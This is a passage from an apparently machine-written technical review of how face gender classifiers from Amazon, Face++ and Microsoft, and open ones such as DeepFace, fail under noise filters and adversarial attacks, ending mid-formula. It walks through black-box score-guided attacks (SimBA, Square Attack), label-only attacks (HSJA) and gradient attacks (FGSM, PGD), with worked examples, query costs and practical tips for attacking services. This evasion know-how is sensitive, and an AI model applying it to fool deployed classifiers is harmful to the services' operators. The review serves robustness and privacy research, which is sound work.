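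Higher accuracy for one sex on grainy images is not evidence of robustness, because grain may shift every score in the same direction. For example, a classifier might give each face a score between 0 and 1 and label it "female" above 0.5. If grain adds about 0.2 to every score, a woman and a man who each scored 0.4 now score 0.6, so the woman's label becomes correct and the man's becomes wrong.

The direction of the shift depends on the system. Libfaceid's predictions moved towards "female", as Face++'s did, and its accuracy on women from the Global North rose from 30% to 65%. DeepFace's predictions moved towards "male". Under the weaker noise, its accuracy reached 100% on Global South men and fell from 26% to 13% on Global South women.

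DeepFace seems to default to "male". The researchers examined it with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to a prediction. When DeepFace predicted "male", it relied mainly on a strip from the forehead to the mouth, especially the nose. When it predicted "female", the highlighted areas followed no pattern. Yet when a mask covered the nose and mouth, DeepFace classified 97% of men correctly and mislabelled more women than it did without the mask.

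DeepFace's "female" label is unreliable even without noise. Doh and colleagues tested it on artificial faces and found that it correctly labelled 68.7% of women's faces made from a prompt with the word "happy", but only 11.3% of those made with "unhappy". The faces came from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, which may also have given the unhappy women more masculine features.

Amazon's errors often lean towards "female". With the newsprint filter, Amazon was 64 percentage points less accurate for men than for women on the multiracial Chicago portraits. In the main Chicago set, the same filter made it 71.8 points less accurate for Black men than for White women. Amazon found every face in that set, so it must have labelled at least 71% of the Black men "female". The filter had the opposite effect on Face++, which was 69 points more accurate for men than for women on the multiracial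 portraits.

Amazon may also lean towards the female label on unaltered photographs. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) compared people with the condition to a control group. Amazon recognised 85% of the men with Down syndrome as male, against 94% of the men in the control group, and mislabelled none of the women with the condition. This tendency does not hold in every dataset, since the weaker noise reduced Amazon's accuracy more on women than on men in the cricketer photographs.

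### Which groups lose most

In the 2022 audit, Jaiswal and colleagues also split each dataset by sex and ethnicity and measured the gap in gender-prediction accuracy between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups.

| Largest gap between groups (points) | Amazon | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebSET, unaltered | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| CelebSET, spread | 5.5 | 17.5 | 6.5 |
| CelebSET, RGB noise | 1.75 | 22.75 | 36.25 |
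| FairFace, unaltered | 10.0 | 15.8 | 20.2 |
| FairFace, spread | 14.0 | 14.0 | 22.4 |
| FairFace, RGB noise | 73.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Chicago, unaltered | 7.7 | 21.3 | 1.0 |
| Chicago, RGB noise | 20.1 | 25.8 | 4.8 |
| Chicago, newsprint | 71.8 | 93.3 | 11.5 |

The largest accuracy gap was 93.3 points, between Latino men and Black women. Accuracy for Latino men cannot exceed 100%, so Face++ correctly labeled at most 7 of the 104 Black women. It failed to detect 174 faces in this test, so an unknown share of its errors on Black women were undetected faces.

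On FairFace images with RGB noise, Amazon was least accurate for East Asian men. It was most accurate for East Asian women according to the paper's table, but for Latina women according to its summary. If the table is right, the noise had nearly opposite effects on men and women of the same ethnicity, which fits a shift towards predicting "female". All three services were most accurate for women and least accurate for men in this test. This pattern was absent on unaltered FairFace images, where Face++ was most accurate for Latino men and least accurate for Black women.

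Average accuracy can change little while the gap between groups widens. On CelebSET, Spread lowered Face++'s overall accuracy by only about 7 points, but the gap between White women and Black men grew to 17.5 points.

A small gap can be just as misleading. Amazon's gap of 1.75 points under RGB noise on CelebSET is not evidence of fairness, because Amazon found only 20 faces. Each group has 400 images, so the gap could not have exceeded 5 points even if all 20 faces had belonged to one group. The effect is clearer in the audit's results for smiles, where Amazon's largest gap shrank from 6.5 points to 1.25 because it could no longer analyse anyone's smile.

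Gaps between groups also narrowed in the cricketer audit as accuracy fell. On unaltered portraits, DeepFace was 50 points more accurate for women from the Global North than for women from the Global South. Under the stronger noise, the gap was 12.5 points, with DeepFace correctly classifying about 15% of women from the Global North and 3% of women from the Global South. Microsoft's gap between men and women shrank from 5.9 points to 2.3 as its accuracy for both fell below 70%.

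On unaltered portraits in that audit, the largest accuracy gap between men and women from the same region was 38.5 points among commercial services (Face++) and 83.4 points among open models (Libfaceid), both for the Global South. Greyscale raised the largest commercial gap to 45.8 points, again for Face++. Under the stronger RGB noise, DeepFace correctly labelled virtually every man from the Global South but only 3% of the women, a gap of 97 points.

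These maximums need some caution because they compare the best and worst of 14 groups, picked after the fact, which produces a larger gap than comparing two groups chosen in advance. The smallest Chicago groups also have only 52 people, so one person moves the result by about 2 points. Chance can explain gaps of a few points in groups this small, but not gaps of 70 or 90.

### A larger test with milder damage

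Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) ran a much larger test of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's services in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*. They applied 15 standard corruptions, each at five strengths, to 66,662 pictures from four datasets. The corruptions included random noise, several kinds of blur, artificial snow and fog, low contrast and JPEG compression. In May 2021 they sent the services more than five million images, at a cost of about $17,500.

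Their main measure was detection error, which they counted whenever a service found a different number of faces in the altered picture than in the original. Every service had an average error rate of at least 7% on every dataset, and noise was among the corruptions that caused the most errors.

They tested gender prediction only on Amazon's service, because Google's service and the Microsoft model they chose didn't return gender. They used frames from videos of actors who had stated their own gender. Amazon's error rate rose from 9.1% on unaltered frames to 21.6% on corrupted ones. It was 32% under Gaussian noise, the kind of randomness that RGB noise adds. Zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, raised the error rate most, to 61%. Frosted-glass blur made no statistically significant difference.

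This analysis has as many results as images, so the researchers seem to have counted a missed face as a wrong gender. Under Gaussian noise, the number of faces changed in 29% of images, so missed faces could account for nearly all of the 32%. Under zoom blur, it changed in 43%, so at least 18 of the 61 percentage points must be wrong labels on faces that Amazon did find. As on FairFace and CelebSET, whether Amazon's detector or its classifier fails first depends on the picture and the damage.

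In these gender results too, men were misclassified more often than women. On Adience, a set of cropped snapshots, the odds of a wrong gender prediction were 2.1 times as high for men as for women, and on UTKFace they were 2.8 times as high. Across all three services, the odds of a face-count error were almost equal for men and women, so missed faces can hardly explain the difference. A tendency to predict "female" can explain it. The ratios combine corrupted images with a small number of originals, so they don't show how much of that tendency existed before the corruption.

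A follow-up by Dooley, Wei and colleagues, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), added three academic detectors and compared the position of each bounding box instead of only counting faces. Corruption disturbed the results more for men than for women in 19 of 24 combinations of detector and dataset. The effect was also larger for older people and, in the one dataset with skin-tone ratings, for people with darker skin. The commercial detectors showed no less disparity between groups than the academic ones, whose developers had not tried to make them fair. The researchers speculate that women's hair makes the head larger in the picture and so easier to locate, but they had no data to test this.

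The differences between groups were small in the 2021 data. On the video frames, the face-count error was 9.7% for darker skin and 8.5% for lighter skin, while dim lighting raised it from 7.8% to 12.5%. The other audits found gaps of 30 to 90 points, but they measured these under single, severe filters and between the most extreme pair of groups. Dooley and colleagues averaged over mild and severe damage and over broad groups, so their figures reflect everyday photographs better than the other audits do but are less useful for estimating what a determined person could achieve.

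Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on commercial gender classifiers in 2025 or 2026, so the figures for Amazon and Face++ describe products that are several years old. Microsoft has since withdrawn its gender prediction feature. Newer work addresses related questions. *FairSAM* (2025), for example, proposes a measure of how unequally image corruption reduces accuracy across groups.

### Whether the filters are adversarial

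Jaiswal and colleagues call their work an "adversarial audit", although they did not search for changes that fool the services. Dooley and colleagues also applied Gaussian noise, but they call their corruptions "natural" and state that they did not study adversarial noise. In their 2022 paper, they nevertheless describe an earlier study of gender, age and smile prediction, evidently the Kharagpur audit, as research on adversarial noise.

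There is a case for using "adversarial" more broadly. The Kharagpur researchers chose GIMP because people outside universities can use it, and someone who adds grain to a photograph to avoid classification is an adversary in the ordinary sense. A person who knows the audit's results could also match the filter to the service, such as newsprint for Amazon and a mask for Microsoft, which is a very crude form of optimisation.

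The term "adversarial" can mislead readers about what the percentages mean. An audit that makes one noisy copy of each photograph measures how often a random change causes an error, whereas an attacker can make many copies and keep one that is mislabeled. Suppose random grain causes a wrong label for a particular face one time in ten. The audit would most likely record that face as correctly classified, but an attacker who tried 20 independent copies would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that is mislabeled. Accuracy under a noise filter therefore better reflects reliability with bad photographs, and accuracy against someone who keeps trying will usually be lower.

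## Black-box attacks guided by the returned score: SimBA and its relatives

If a service returns a confidence score, an attacker can use it to check whether each change to an image helped. An attacker who instead sends 20 grainy copies of a photograph and keeps the one that fools the classifier learns nothing from the other 19. SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) builds an adversarial image from many small changes that each lowered the score. Guo and colleagues published it in 2019, and their code is fewer than 20 lines long.

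### One random direction at a time

SimBA works through a fixed set of directions. A direction is a pattern of brightness changes that the attacker can add to an image or subtract from it. The set is orthonormal, which means that each pattern has an L2 norm of 1 and any two are at right angles, so a step along one never cancels or repeats a step along another. The attacker chooses a step size, e, and then repeats this procedure:

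1. Pick an unused direction at random, add e times its pattern to the image, and send the result to the service.
2. If the score for the correct label falls, keep the change.
3. If it doesn't fall, subtract the pattern instead, and keep that change if the score falls.
4. If neither version lowers the score, drop the direction and pick another.

The search ends when the label changes or the attacker runs out of queries.

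Suppose a service gives a woman's photograph a score of 92.0 for "female". With invented scores, the first three directions might go like this:

| Direction | Score after adding | Score after subtracting | Outcome | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91.4 | Not tried | Keep the addition; score is 91.4 | 1 |
| Second | 91.9 | 90.7 | Keep the subtraction; score is 90.7 | 2 |
| Third | 90.9 | 90.8 | Drop the direction; score stays 90.7 | 2 |

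After five queries, the score is 1.3 points lower. The label is still "female", so SimBA continues until the score drops below 50. On real models, Guo and colleagues measured an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per step.

SimBA does not search for the best direction. "Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks", the paper that introduced it, argues that this matters little if the boundary between two labels is close to the image, because many directions then lead towards the boundary.

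"Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks" tests two sets of directions. In the pixel version, each direction is a single colour value of a single pixel. In the low-frequency version, SimBA-DCT, each direction is a wave of light and dark across the whole picture. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), also used in JPEG compression, splits an image into such waves, from broad to fine. SimBA-DCT starts with the broadest eighth of the waves and adds finer ones only after trying all of those.

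Broad waves are usually the better choice for large images. In a test on one network, adding or subtracting a wave lowered the score for 98% of waves, compared with 73% of single pixels. About a quarter of the pixel directions therefore used two queries without lowering the score. However, some images can't be turned into adversarial examples with broad waves alone. Broad waves also lose their advantage on small images. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, the attack needed an average of 353 queries with broad waves and 322 with single pixels.

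### How far the image can move

The right angles between directions put a firm limit on the total change. After T steps, the change to the image is

δ = α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + … + α_T q_T,

where each q is a direction and each α is e, −e or, for a dropped direction, 0. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of a sum of perpendicular steps is the sum of their squared lengths. Since each q has length 1,

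‖δ‖₂² = α₁² + α₂² + … + α_T² ≤ T e², and so ‖δ‖₂ ≤ e√T.

In the example above, SimBA kept two of three steps, so the change has a norm of e√2. With e = 0.2 and T = 1,000, the norm is at most 0.2 × √1,000, or about 6.3, and the search takes roughly 1,400 to 1,500 queries. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 6.3 spread evenly over a colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels would alter each value by about 4 levels out of 255. The low-frequency version spreads its changes roughly this evenly, while the pixel version alters up to 1,000 values by 51 levels each, leaving scattered sharp specks.

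The bound also shows that halving e lets the attacker take four times as many steps within the same L2 budget. Guo and colleagues found that the average fall in the score is almost proportional to the step size, so each of these smaller steps achieves about half as much. Together they lower the score about twice as far, but they need four times as many queries. Small steps therefore suit an attacker who can make many queries, while one limited to a few is better served by large steps and has to accept a more visible change.

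### Results from 2019

The main test used a 50-layer open network and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. The researchers picked 1,000 images that the network initially labelled correctly, set e to 0.2 and tried to make it give any wrong label. They compared SimBA with other attacks, taking some figures from earlier papers.

| Attack | Feedback | Average queries | Average L2 norm | Success rate |
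|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | Label only | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
| Opt-attack | Label only | 71,100 | 6.98 | 100% |
| Low-frequency boundary attack | Label only | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% |
| QL-attack | Score | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits-TD | Score | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA | Score | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA-DCT | Score | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

The paper's text gives 1,232 queries for SimBA-DCT and its table gives 1,283, but either number was a large improvement at the time. The medians were lower, at 944 queries for SimBA and 582 for SimBA-DCT, and one image took only 36. The number of queries also depended on the network, and some images took more than 10,000 on Inception v3, another open model.

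Guo and colleagues also attacked a commercial product, Google Cloud Vision, which returned labels for each image with a probability for each label. They counted an attack as successful if it removed the top three labels. After 5,000 calls, SimBA succeeded on about 70% of 50 images, compared with 25% for the low-frequency boundary attack. In one case, "Gun" and "Weapon" replaced labels for camera equipment. The 70% figure applies to general image labels, not to gender classification, and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points because the sample was only 50 images.

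A year earlier, *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) had reported a similar attack on Clarifai's food recogniser. The attack used about 5,000 queries to change a picture's label from "vegetable", at 87.7% confidence, to "apple", at 90%.

*Distributed Black-box Attack* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) later reported weaker results for SimBA. The researchers built their own cloud service around open image-labelling models and attacked it as a customer would. They allowed 1,000 queries per image and a maximum change of 0.05 to any brightness value. SimBA succeeded on only about 5% of images, whether it attacked the models directly or through the service.

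The difference probably comes mainly from the limit on how much each value can change. The query limit can't be the main reason, because the median of 944 queries in the 2019 test implies that SimBA had already fooled the network on more than half the images by that point. A thousand queries allow about 700 steps, which produce an L2 norm of only 1.3 at 0.05 per step, compared with 5.3 at 0.2. SimBA's pixel version relies on large changes to a few values, which an L-infinity limit prevents.

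### Faster searches since SimBA

Square Attack, which appeared in 2020, suits an L-infinity budget much better. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes the attack as picking a square at a random position, pushing the values inside it to the edge of the permitted range, and judging the result from the returned scores alone. On ImageNet it was 1.8 to 3 times as query-efficient as earlier methods. Square blocks should also survive resizing better than single pixels, because resizing removes fine detail more than coarse detail.

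Reported query counts for Square Attack vary widely. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists an average of 401 queries and a success rate of 99.8% on an ImageNet network, with an L2 norm of 5. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the attack needs a few dozen queries. Different perturbation budgets may explain the gap. On a 224-pixel colour crop, an L-infinity limit of 0.05 allows an L2 norm of up to about 19, far more than 5.

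Other methods move a group of candidate images. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) tests one that moves 50 altered copies of an image, with random noise, towards an average that favours the best-scoring copies. On CIFAR-10 it needed an average of 494 queries to force a chosen wrong label, compared with 1,822 for a method that estimates the gradient from random trials. Both always succeeded while changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, but the group method lost its advantage on some harder tasks.

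Most of these figures come from models on the researchers' own computers, which makes the attacks look more effective than they are. Wu and colleagues point out that many experiments add the change after the image has been resized, although an outsider can't know what size the hidden model uses. Some also send brightness values that no image file could contain. When Wu's team sent ordinary image files to their cloud service, Square Attack succeeded less often and needed more queries.

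### What changes with a gender service

These searches need a confidence score, and some gender services may not return one. A returned score may also be too coarse to guide the search. Lowering "female" from 99 to 50 in 1,000 steps requires an average drop of about 0.05 points per step. SkyBiometry returns whole numbers, so most of these steps would leave the returned score unchanged, and SimBA would discard them. Steps 20 times as large would produce visible drops, but the same L2 budget would allow only 1/400 as many.

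Image files cause a second rounding problem because they normally store brightness in whole levels from 0 to 255. A low-frequency step of 0.2 spreads over all 50,176 values in one colour channel of a 224-pixel image, changing each by less than half a level. If the attacker rounds the picture before sending it, the first step disappears and the service receives the original photograph. SimBA-DCT therefore needs larger steps against a real service than against a model that accepts fractions. JPEG compression can erase more of the pattern, but an attacker can avoid this by sending PNG files to services that accept them, such as Rekognition.

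The service also crops the face before classifying it. If the face covers a tenth of the photograph, about nine in ten random pixel changes fall on the background and waste queries. When the service returns a bounding box, the attacker can avoid this by searching only inside it. Shrinking the crop before classification weakens single-pixel changes more than broad patterns.

A step may also stop the detector from finding the face. The service then returns no gender score to guide the search, which ends unless the attacker undoes the step.

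Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 image queries when Guo and colleagues ran their test, so SimBA's ImageNet average of 1,665 queries would have cost about $2.50 per image. They estimated that some rival attacks could cost up to $150 per image. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* reports that Clarifai charged $1.20 per 1,000 queries in 2018.

Time can be a bigger obstacle than money. Wu and colleagues give a typical response time of 0.5 to 2 seconds, so 1,665 queries take between 14 minutes and just under an hour. Their tests on 100 images took 120 hours. Attacking several images at once made the work about five times faster. For a single image, SimBA normally waits for each answer before choosing the next step. Wu and colleagues modified it to test a batch of directions simultaneously and add up the ones that helped. The time saved depends on the vendor. Google answered 20 simultaneous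 requests in 1.1 seconds, while the image-labelling company Imagga took 22 seconds. Sending thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account may also attract the vendor's attention.

### When only the label comes back

Without a score, the attacker has to start from a picture that already gets the wrong label. To make a service label a woman's photograph "male", for example, they can take a photograph of a man and blend it towards hers while keeping the label "male".

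HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), a widely used method of this kind, first locates the boundary by repeated halving. If the classifier still labels the midpoint of the blend "male", the boundary lies nearer the woman's picture, and the next query tests the midpoint of that half. Ten queries narrow the interval containing the boundary to about a thousandth of its original length. The attack then submits slightly altered versions of the boundary picture and uses the returned labels to estimate roughly which way the boundary faces. It steps further into the "male" side, moves back towards the woman's photograph until it reaches the boundary, and repeats the process.

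Another family of methods starts at the original photograph and looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, note that measuring the distance in one direction takes a series of binary-search queries. They save queries by using surrogate models to find promising directions, and report better efficiency than 11 earlier methods. A follow-up to this line of work, *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), reports outperforming 13. Both papers tested general image labelling. Label-only attacks still tend to need thousands of queries.

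One label-only experiment did target gender. In *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, Na, Ji and Kim (2022) trained an 18-layer network on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits. The network labelled 98.55% of the held-out portraits correctly. They attacked it with HSJA and with their own variant, Latent-HSJA.

The variant, Latent-HSJA, changes a compact description of a face instead of its pixels. An encoder turns each portrait into 9,216 numbers, from which the image generator StyleGAN2 can redraw the face. Latent-HSJA moves the numbers for the starting face towards those for the original face, redraws the picture at each attempt and checks that the classifier still returns the wrong label. It has far fewer numbers to adjust than the 196,608 brightness values the classifier receives. Every attempt also looks like a face, whereas HSJA's early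 attempts look more like two overlaid photographs.

The success rate is 100% at every stage, because the picture has the wrong label from the start. Extra queries only make it more similar to the original. Na and colleagues measured the similarity with a face-similarity score (higher is better) and with LPIPS, a measure of visible difference (lower is better).

| Queries | Similarity, HSJA | Similarity, Latent-HSJA | LPIPS, HSJA | LPIPS, Latent-HSJA |
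|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.546 | 0.769 | 0.484 | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.340 | 0.052 |
| 3,000 | 0.724 | 0.817 | 0.181 | 0.041 |
| 5,000 | 0.780 | 0.821 | 0.122 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| 20,000 | 0.886 | 0.828 | 0.037 | 0.036 |

Latent-HSJA performs far better than HSJA at 500 queries but barely improves after 3,000. HSJA overtakes it on similarity between 5,000 and 10,000 queries and almost matches it on LPIPS by 20,000. Latent-HSJA is therefore the better choice for an attacker limited to few queries, while ordinary HSJA may be better for one who can make many.

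The comparison favours Latent-HSJA in one respect, because its scores compare the altered face with the generator's redrawing of the original, not with the photograph, and so omit any errors in the redrawing. Gender raises a further problem, because the attack moves between a man's face and a woman's and can alter features such as hair or jaw shape along the way. Neither measure shows whether a person would still see the same gender in the result. If a person would also change their answer, the classifier has not really made a mistake.

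Gender was easier to attack than identity. At 500 queries, Latent-HSJA reached a similarity of 0.769 against the gender model and 0.665 against a model that distinguished 307 people. This is expected because the gender model has only two labels, so any face of the other sex can serve as a starting point.

### The missing test on a commercial gender classifier

No published experiment appears to have tested a commercial gender classifier against SimBA or any other attack that adapts to a service's answers, so the accuracy of these classifiers under such attacks is unknown.

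None of the closest experiments used returned scores to attack a commercial gender classifier. Na and colleagues attacked Clarifai's celebrity recogniser with the company's permission. They tested five pairs of portraits, using about 20,000 queries per attack ($20 at Clarifai's price of $0.001 per query), and reached an average similarity of only 0.694. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) attacked Amazon's face-comparison service, which estimates whether two photographs show the same person. The attack succeeded in up to 13.7% of attempts at the strict threshold that Amazon recommends for law enforcement. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible-Face*, tested gender on Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Face++, but they computed their changes on other models, as Mao and colleagues had done.

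Results for general image labelling can't replace the missing results for gender classifiers, because it isn't clear whether they would overstate or understate how easy a gender classifier is to fool. An ImageNet network has 999 wrong labels, and some are close to the right one, such as a similar breed of dog, so a small change to the image may be enough. A gender classifier has only one wrong label and may start out very confident, which could make it harder to fool. But an attack on it has to cross only one decision boundary, whereas the Google test required removing three labels at once.

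Cost is probably not the reason the test hasn't been done. A million queries, or 5,000 for each of 200 photographs, would cost about $1,000 at the Clarifai price, or up to $3,500 at the average price that Dooley and colleagues paid for their much larger study of noise and blur.

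## Gradient attacks on gender classifiers whose model is known

Someone who has a copy of a gender classifier can use its gradients to calculate how to change every pixel at once, instead of searching by trial and error as SimBA does. Nobody outside Amazon or Face++ has the gradients of those companies' classifiers, so these white-box attacks are tested on open models, and the results don't show whether the altered pictures would also fool a commercial service.

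### The gradient and the one-step attack

Developers train a network with a loss function, which gives a large number when the network's answer is wrong. A common loss for two labels is

J = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. J is 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. During training, software keeps the photographs fixed and adjusts the network's weights to lower J. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the photograph to raise J.

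The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ, has one entry for each brightness value, giving the rate at which J changes as that value rises. Backpropagation computes the gradient by running the image through the network, then applying the chain rule one layer at a time from the loss back to the pixels. For a colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels, one backward pass gives all 150,528 entries. Estimating them by changing one value at a time would take at least 150,528 queries.

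The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses this gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

Every brightness value moves by exactly ε, up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative. To a linear approximation, a small change δ raises the loss by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where g is the gradient. When no value may change by more than ε, this sum is largest if every value changes by the full ε in the direction of its gradient entry's sign, so the attack uses only the signs.

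FGSM would be the best possible L-infinity attack if the network's score changed linearly with the pixel values. A real network's score is nonlinear, so the gradient at the original photograph predicts the score poorly once the pixel changes get larger.

### PGD and a worked example

PGD deals with the curvature by taking smaller steps and computing a new gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ)) ).

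Here α is the step size and Π is the projection that brings the picture back inside the budget. With an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range 0 to 255. With an L2 budget, each step is α · g / ‖g‖₂, so pixels with larger gradients change more. If the total change δ is then longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂.

Take a grey picture of a woman with only three pixels, whose values are 100, 150 and 200. A linear classifier computes the score

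s = 0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ − 23.4

and answers "female" when s is above 0. A sigmoid turns s into the probability of "female", p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The original score is 20 − 15 + 20 − 23.4 = 1.6, so p is 83%.

For this classifier, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the weights. At the start that is −0.168 × (0.2, −0.1, 0.1), or about (−0.034, +0.017, −0.017). The signs are −, + and −, so the attacker should darken the outer pixels and brighten the middle one. With a budget of 5 and a step size of 3, PGD proceeds as follows:

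| | Pixel values | Score | Probability of "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 150, 200 | 1.6 | 83% |
| After step 1 | 97, 153, 197 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Step 2, before projection | 94, 156, 194 | −0.8 | 31% |
| Step 2, after projection | 95, 155, 195 | −0.4 | 40% |

The second step leaves each pixel 6 levels from its original value, one more than the budget allows, so the projection moves each back by one level. The score is still negative and the label is now "male".

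FGSM with a budget of 5 would have produced the same image in one step, because the gradient of a linear classifier never changes sign. PGD's extra steps help only when the network is nonlinear.

### Why accuracy usually falls close to zero

Random noise of the same size would rarely have worked on the three-pixel picture. If each pixel moves up or down by 5 at random, only one of the eight combinations lowers the score by more than 1.6.

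The gap between the effects of guided changes and random noise widens with the number of pixels. If a classifier has n inputs with weights of equal size, changes that all push the score the same way add up in proportion to n, while random changes mostly cancel and typically add up in proportion to √n. For the 224-pixel crop, √n is about 388, so the guided change moves the score roughly 388 times as far as noise with the same budget. Real networks have unequal weights and are nonlinear, but the calculation shows how a pattern too faint to notice can outweigh the facial features the classifier detects.

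Ordinary training also does little to prevent this, because it rewards correct answers on the training photographs but not on slightly altered versions of them. Adversarial training is meant to address this by adding attacked pictures to the training set.

PGD's result still depends on several choices:

- **Budget.** The three-pixel label cannot flip at all with an L-infinity budget below 4, because the largest possible fall in the score is 0.4 times the budget.
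- **Step size and number of steps.** Their product has to be at least as large as the budget, or PGD never reaches the edge of the permitted region. Steps that are too large make the picture jump between opposite edges.
- **Random start.** PGD can begin from a random point inside the budget instead of the original photograph. If the gradient at the original is zero or misleading, this gives the attack another chance, and a tester can repeat it from several points and keep the worst result.
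- **Norm.** An L-infinity budget spreads the change over every pixel, while an L2 budget lets the attack concentrate it where the gradient is large.

### Accuracy of open gender classifiers under attack

The most complete figures for gender predate 2025, so they are out of date as a guide to current architectures. *Defense-GAN* (2018), which proposes a defence, reports FGSM results for four undefended networks that predict gender from CelebA images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. CelebA contains about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-concept adversarial attacks*, ran 200 steps of PGD against ResNet50 classifiers, using 1,000 images each from CelebA and UTKFace.

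| Gender classifier | Attack and budget | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four networks, CelebA | FGSM, 0.3 | 95–97% | 5–10% |
| ResNet50, CelebA | PGD, L2, 4 | 93.8% | 3.7% |
| ResNet50, CelebA | PGD, L-infinity, 0.3 | 93.8% | 0% |
| ResNet50, UTKFace | PGD, L2, 4 | 99% | 33.8% |
| ResNet50, UTKFace | PGD, L-infinity, 0.3 | 99% | 7% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the budget of 0.3 lets every value change by about 77 levels out of 255, which anyone would notice. The L2 result on CelebA is more impressive, because a norm of 4 spread evenly over a 224-pixel colour crop changes each value by fewer than 3 levels.

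Belavadi and colleagues say their L-infinity figure is smaller because such attacks are generally stronger. But on a crop of that size, an L-infinity budget of 0.3 permits an L2 norm of up to 116, about 29 times the L2 budget they used. The difference between the two rows for each dataset may therefore reflect the budgets more than the norms.

The UTKFace results may also overstate robustness. The researchers tried several budgets and kept 4 for L2 and 0.3 for L-infinity because these gave the strongest attacks. A larger budget allows every altered image that a smaller one does, so a thorough attack cannot get weaker as the budget grows. If larger budgets did worse, PGD failed to find changes that would have worked. The step sizes of 0.8 and 0.06 reach the edge of the budget in five steps, so the number of steps would not explain this failure.

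In *Defense-GAN*, taking a small random step before FGSM made little consistent difference. One network's accuracy was 5.6% with the random step and 8.7% without it, while another's was 17.9% with it and 10% without. With a single gradient, a random step can weaken the attack as easily as strengthen it.

Attacking a gender classifier also makes other predictions less accurate. On CelebA, Belavadi and colleagues found that the L2 attack on gender lowered the accuracy of a separate age classifier from 85.7% to 64.1% and that of a glasses classifier from 98.7% to 88.4%. When they added a loss term that rewards a correct glasses label, glasses accuracy rose to 99.6%, but gender accuracy was 15.3%, compared with 3.7% for the unrestricted attack. Someone can thus hide their gender from one model and keep most other labels intact, but the attack succeeds less often and requires the gradients of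 every model involved.

### Very small changes and retrained classifiers

Rezgui, Strisciuglio and Veldhuis studied smaller budgets in *Enhancing Soft Biometric Face Template Privacy with Mutual Information-Based Image Attacks*. Their gender classifier was a small network that took as input the features computed by a face-recognition model. They tested it on 5,000 images from each of three datasets, with equal numbers of men and women.

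FGSM lowered accuracy the most at a budget of no more than 0.015, or about 4 levels out of 255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Random signs with the same budget had little effect. Larger budgets did not make FGSM more effective, as expected, because it takes a single long step along a gradient that is accurate only near the original image.

Rezgui and colleagues also proposed a variant that does not use the gender classifier. A separate network estimates how much information about gender the face-recognition features contain, and the attack changes the picture to lower that estimate. They call the variant black-box, but it still needs the gradients of the face-recognition model, so it would not work directly on a closed service.

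The attacks fooled one classifier but left gender information in the features. When the researchers trained new classifiers on features from the altered pictures, the lowest accuracy after FGSM was 82% on one dataset and 79% on another. Their own variant lowered both to 75%. Unless the change was very small, the new classifiers were more accurate than on unaltered pictures, perhaps because they had learned from the attack's noise. Altering a photograph for privacy therefore protects a person against the classifier they attacked, but much less against someone who collects altered photographs and trains a new one.

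Image changes meant to fool a gender classifier can also disrupt face matching. Rezgui and Bassit (2021), in *Transferability Analysis of an Adversarial Attack on Gender Classification to Face Recognition*, computed FGSM changes on a gender classifier and found that they also disrupted a separately trained face-recognition network of the same design. A follow-up, *Transferability analysis of adversarial attacks on gender classification to face recognition* (2022), found the same for FGSM when every image was changed by the same amount, but not for a second attack. The second attack better suits someone who wants to hide their gender while remaining recognisable to a matching system.

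### Which attributes flip easily

Earlier work compared gender with other facial attributes. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) trained a separate 16-layer network for each of CelebA's 40 attributes, such as "Male", "Young" and "Wavy Hair". They then introduced the fast flipping attribute method (FFA), which they extended in *Facial Attributes* (2018).

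Each network returns a score f(x) that is positive if the attribute is present and negative if it is absent. FFA moves the picture in the direction that brings this score towards zero:

change = −w · f(x) · ∇ₓf(x).

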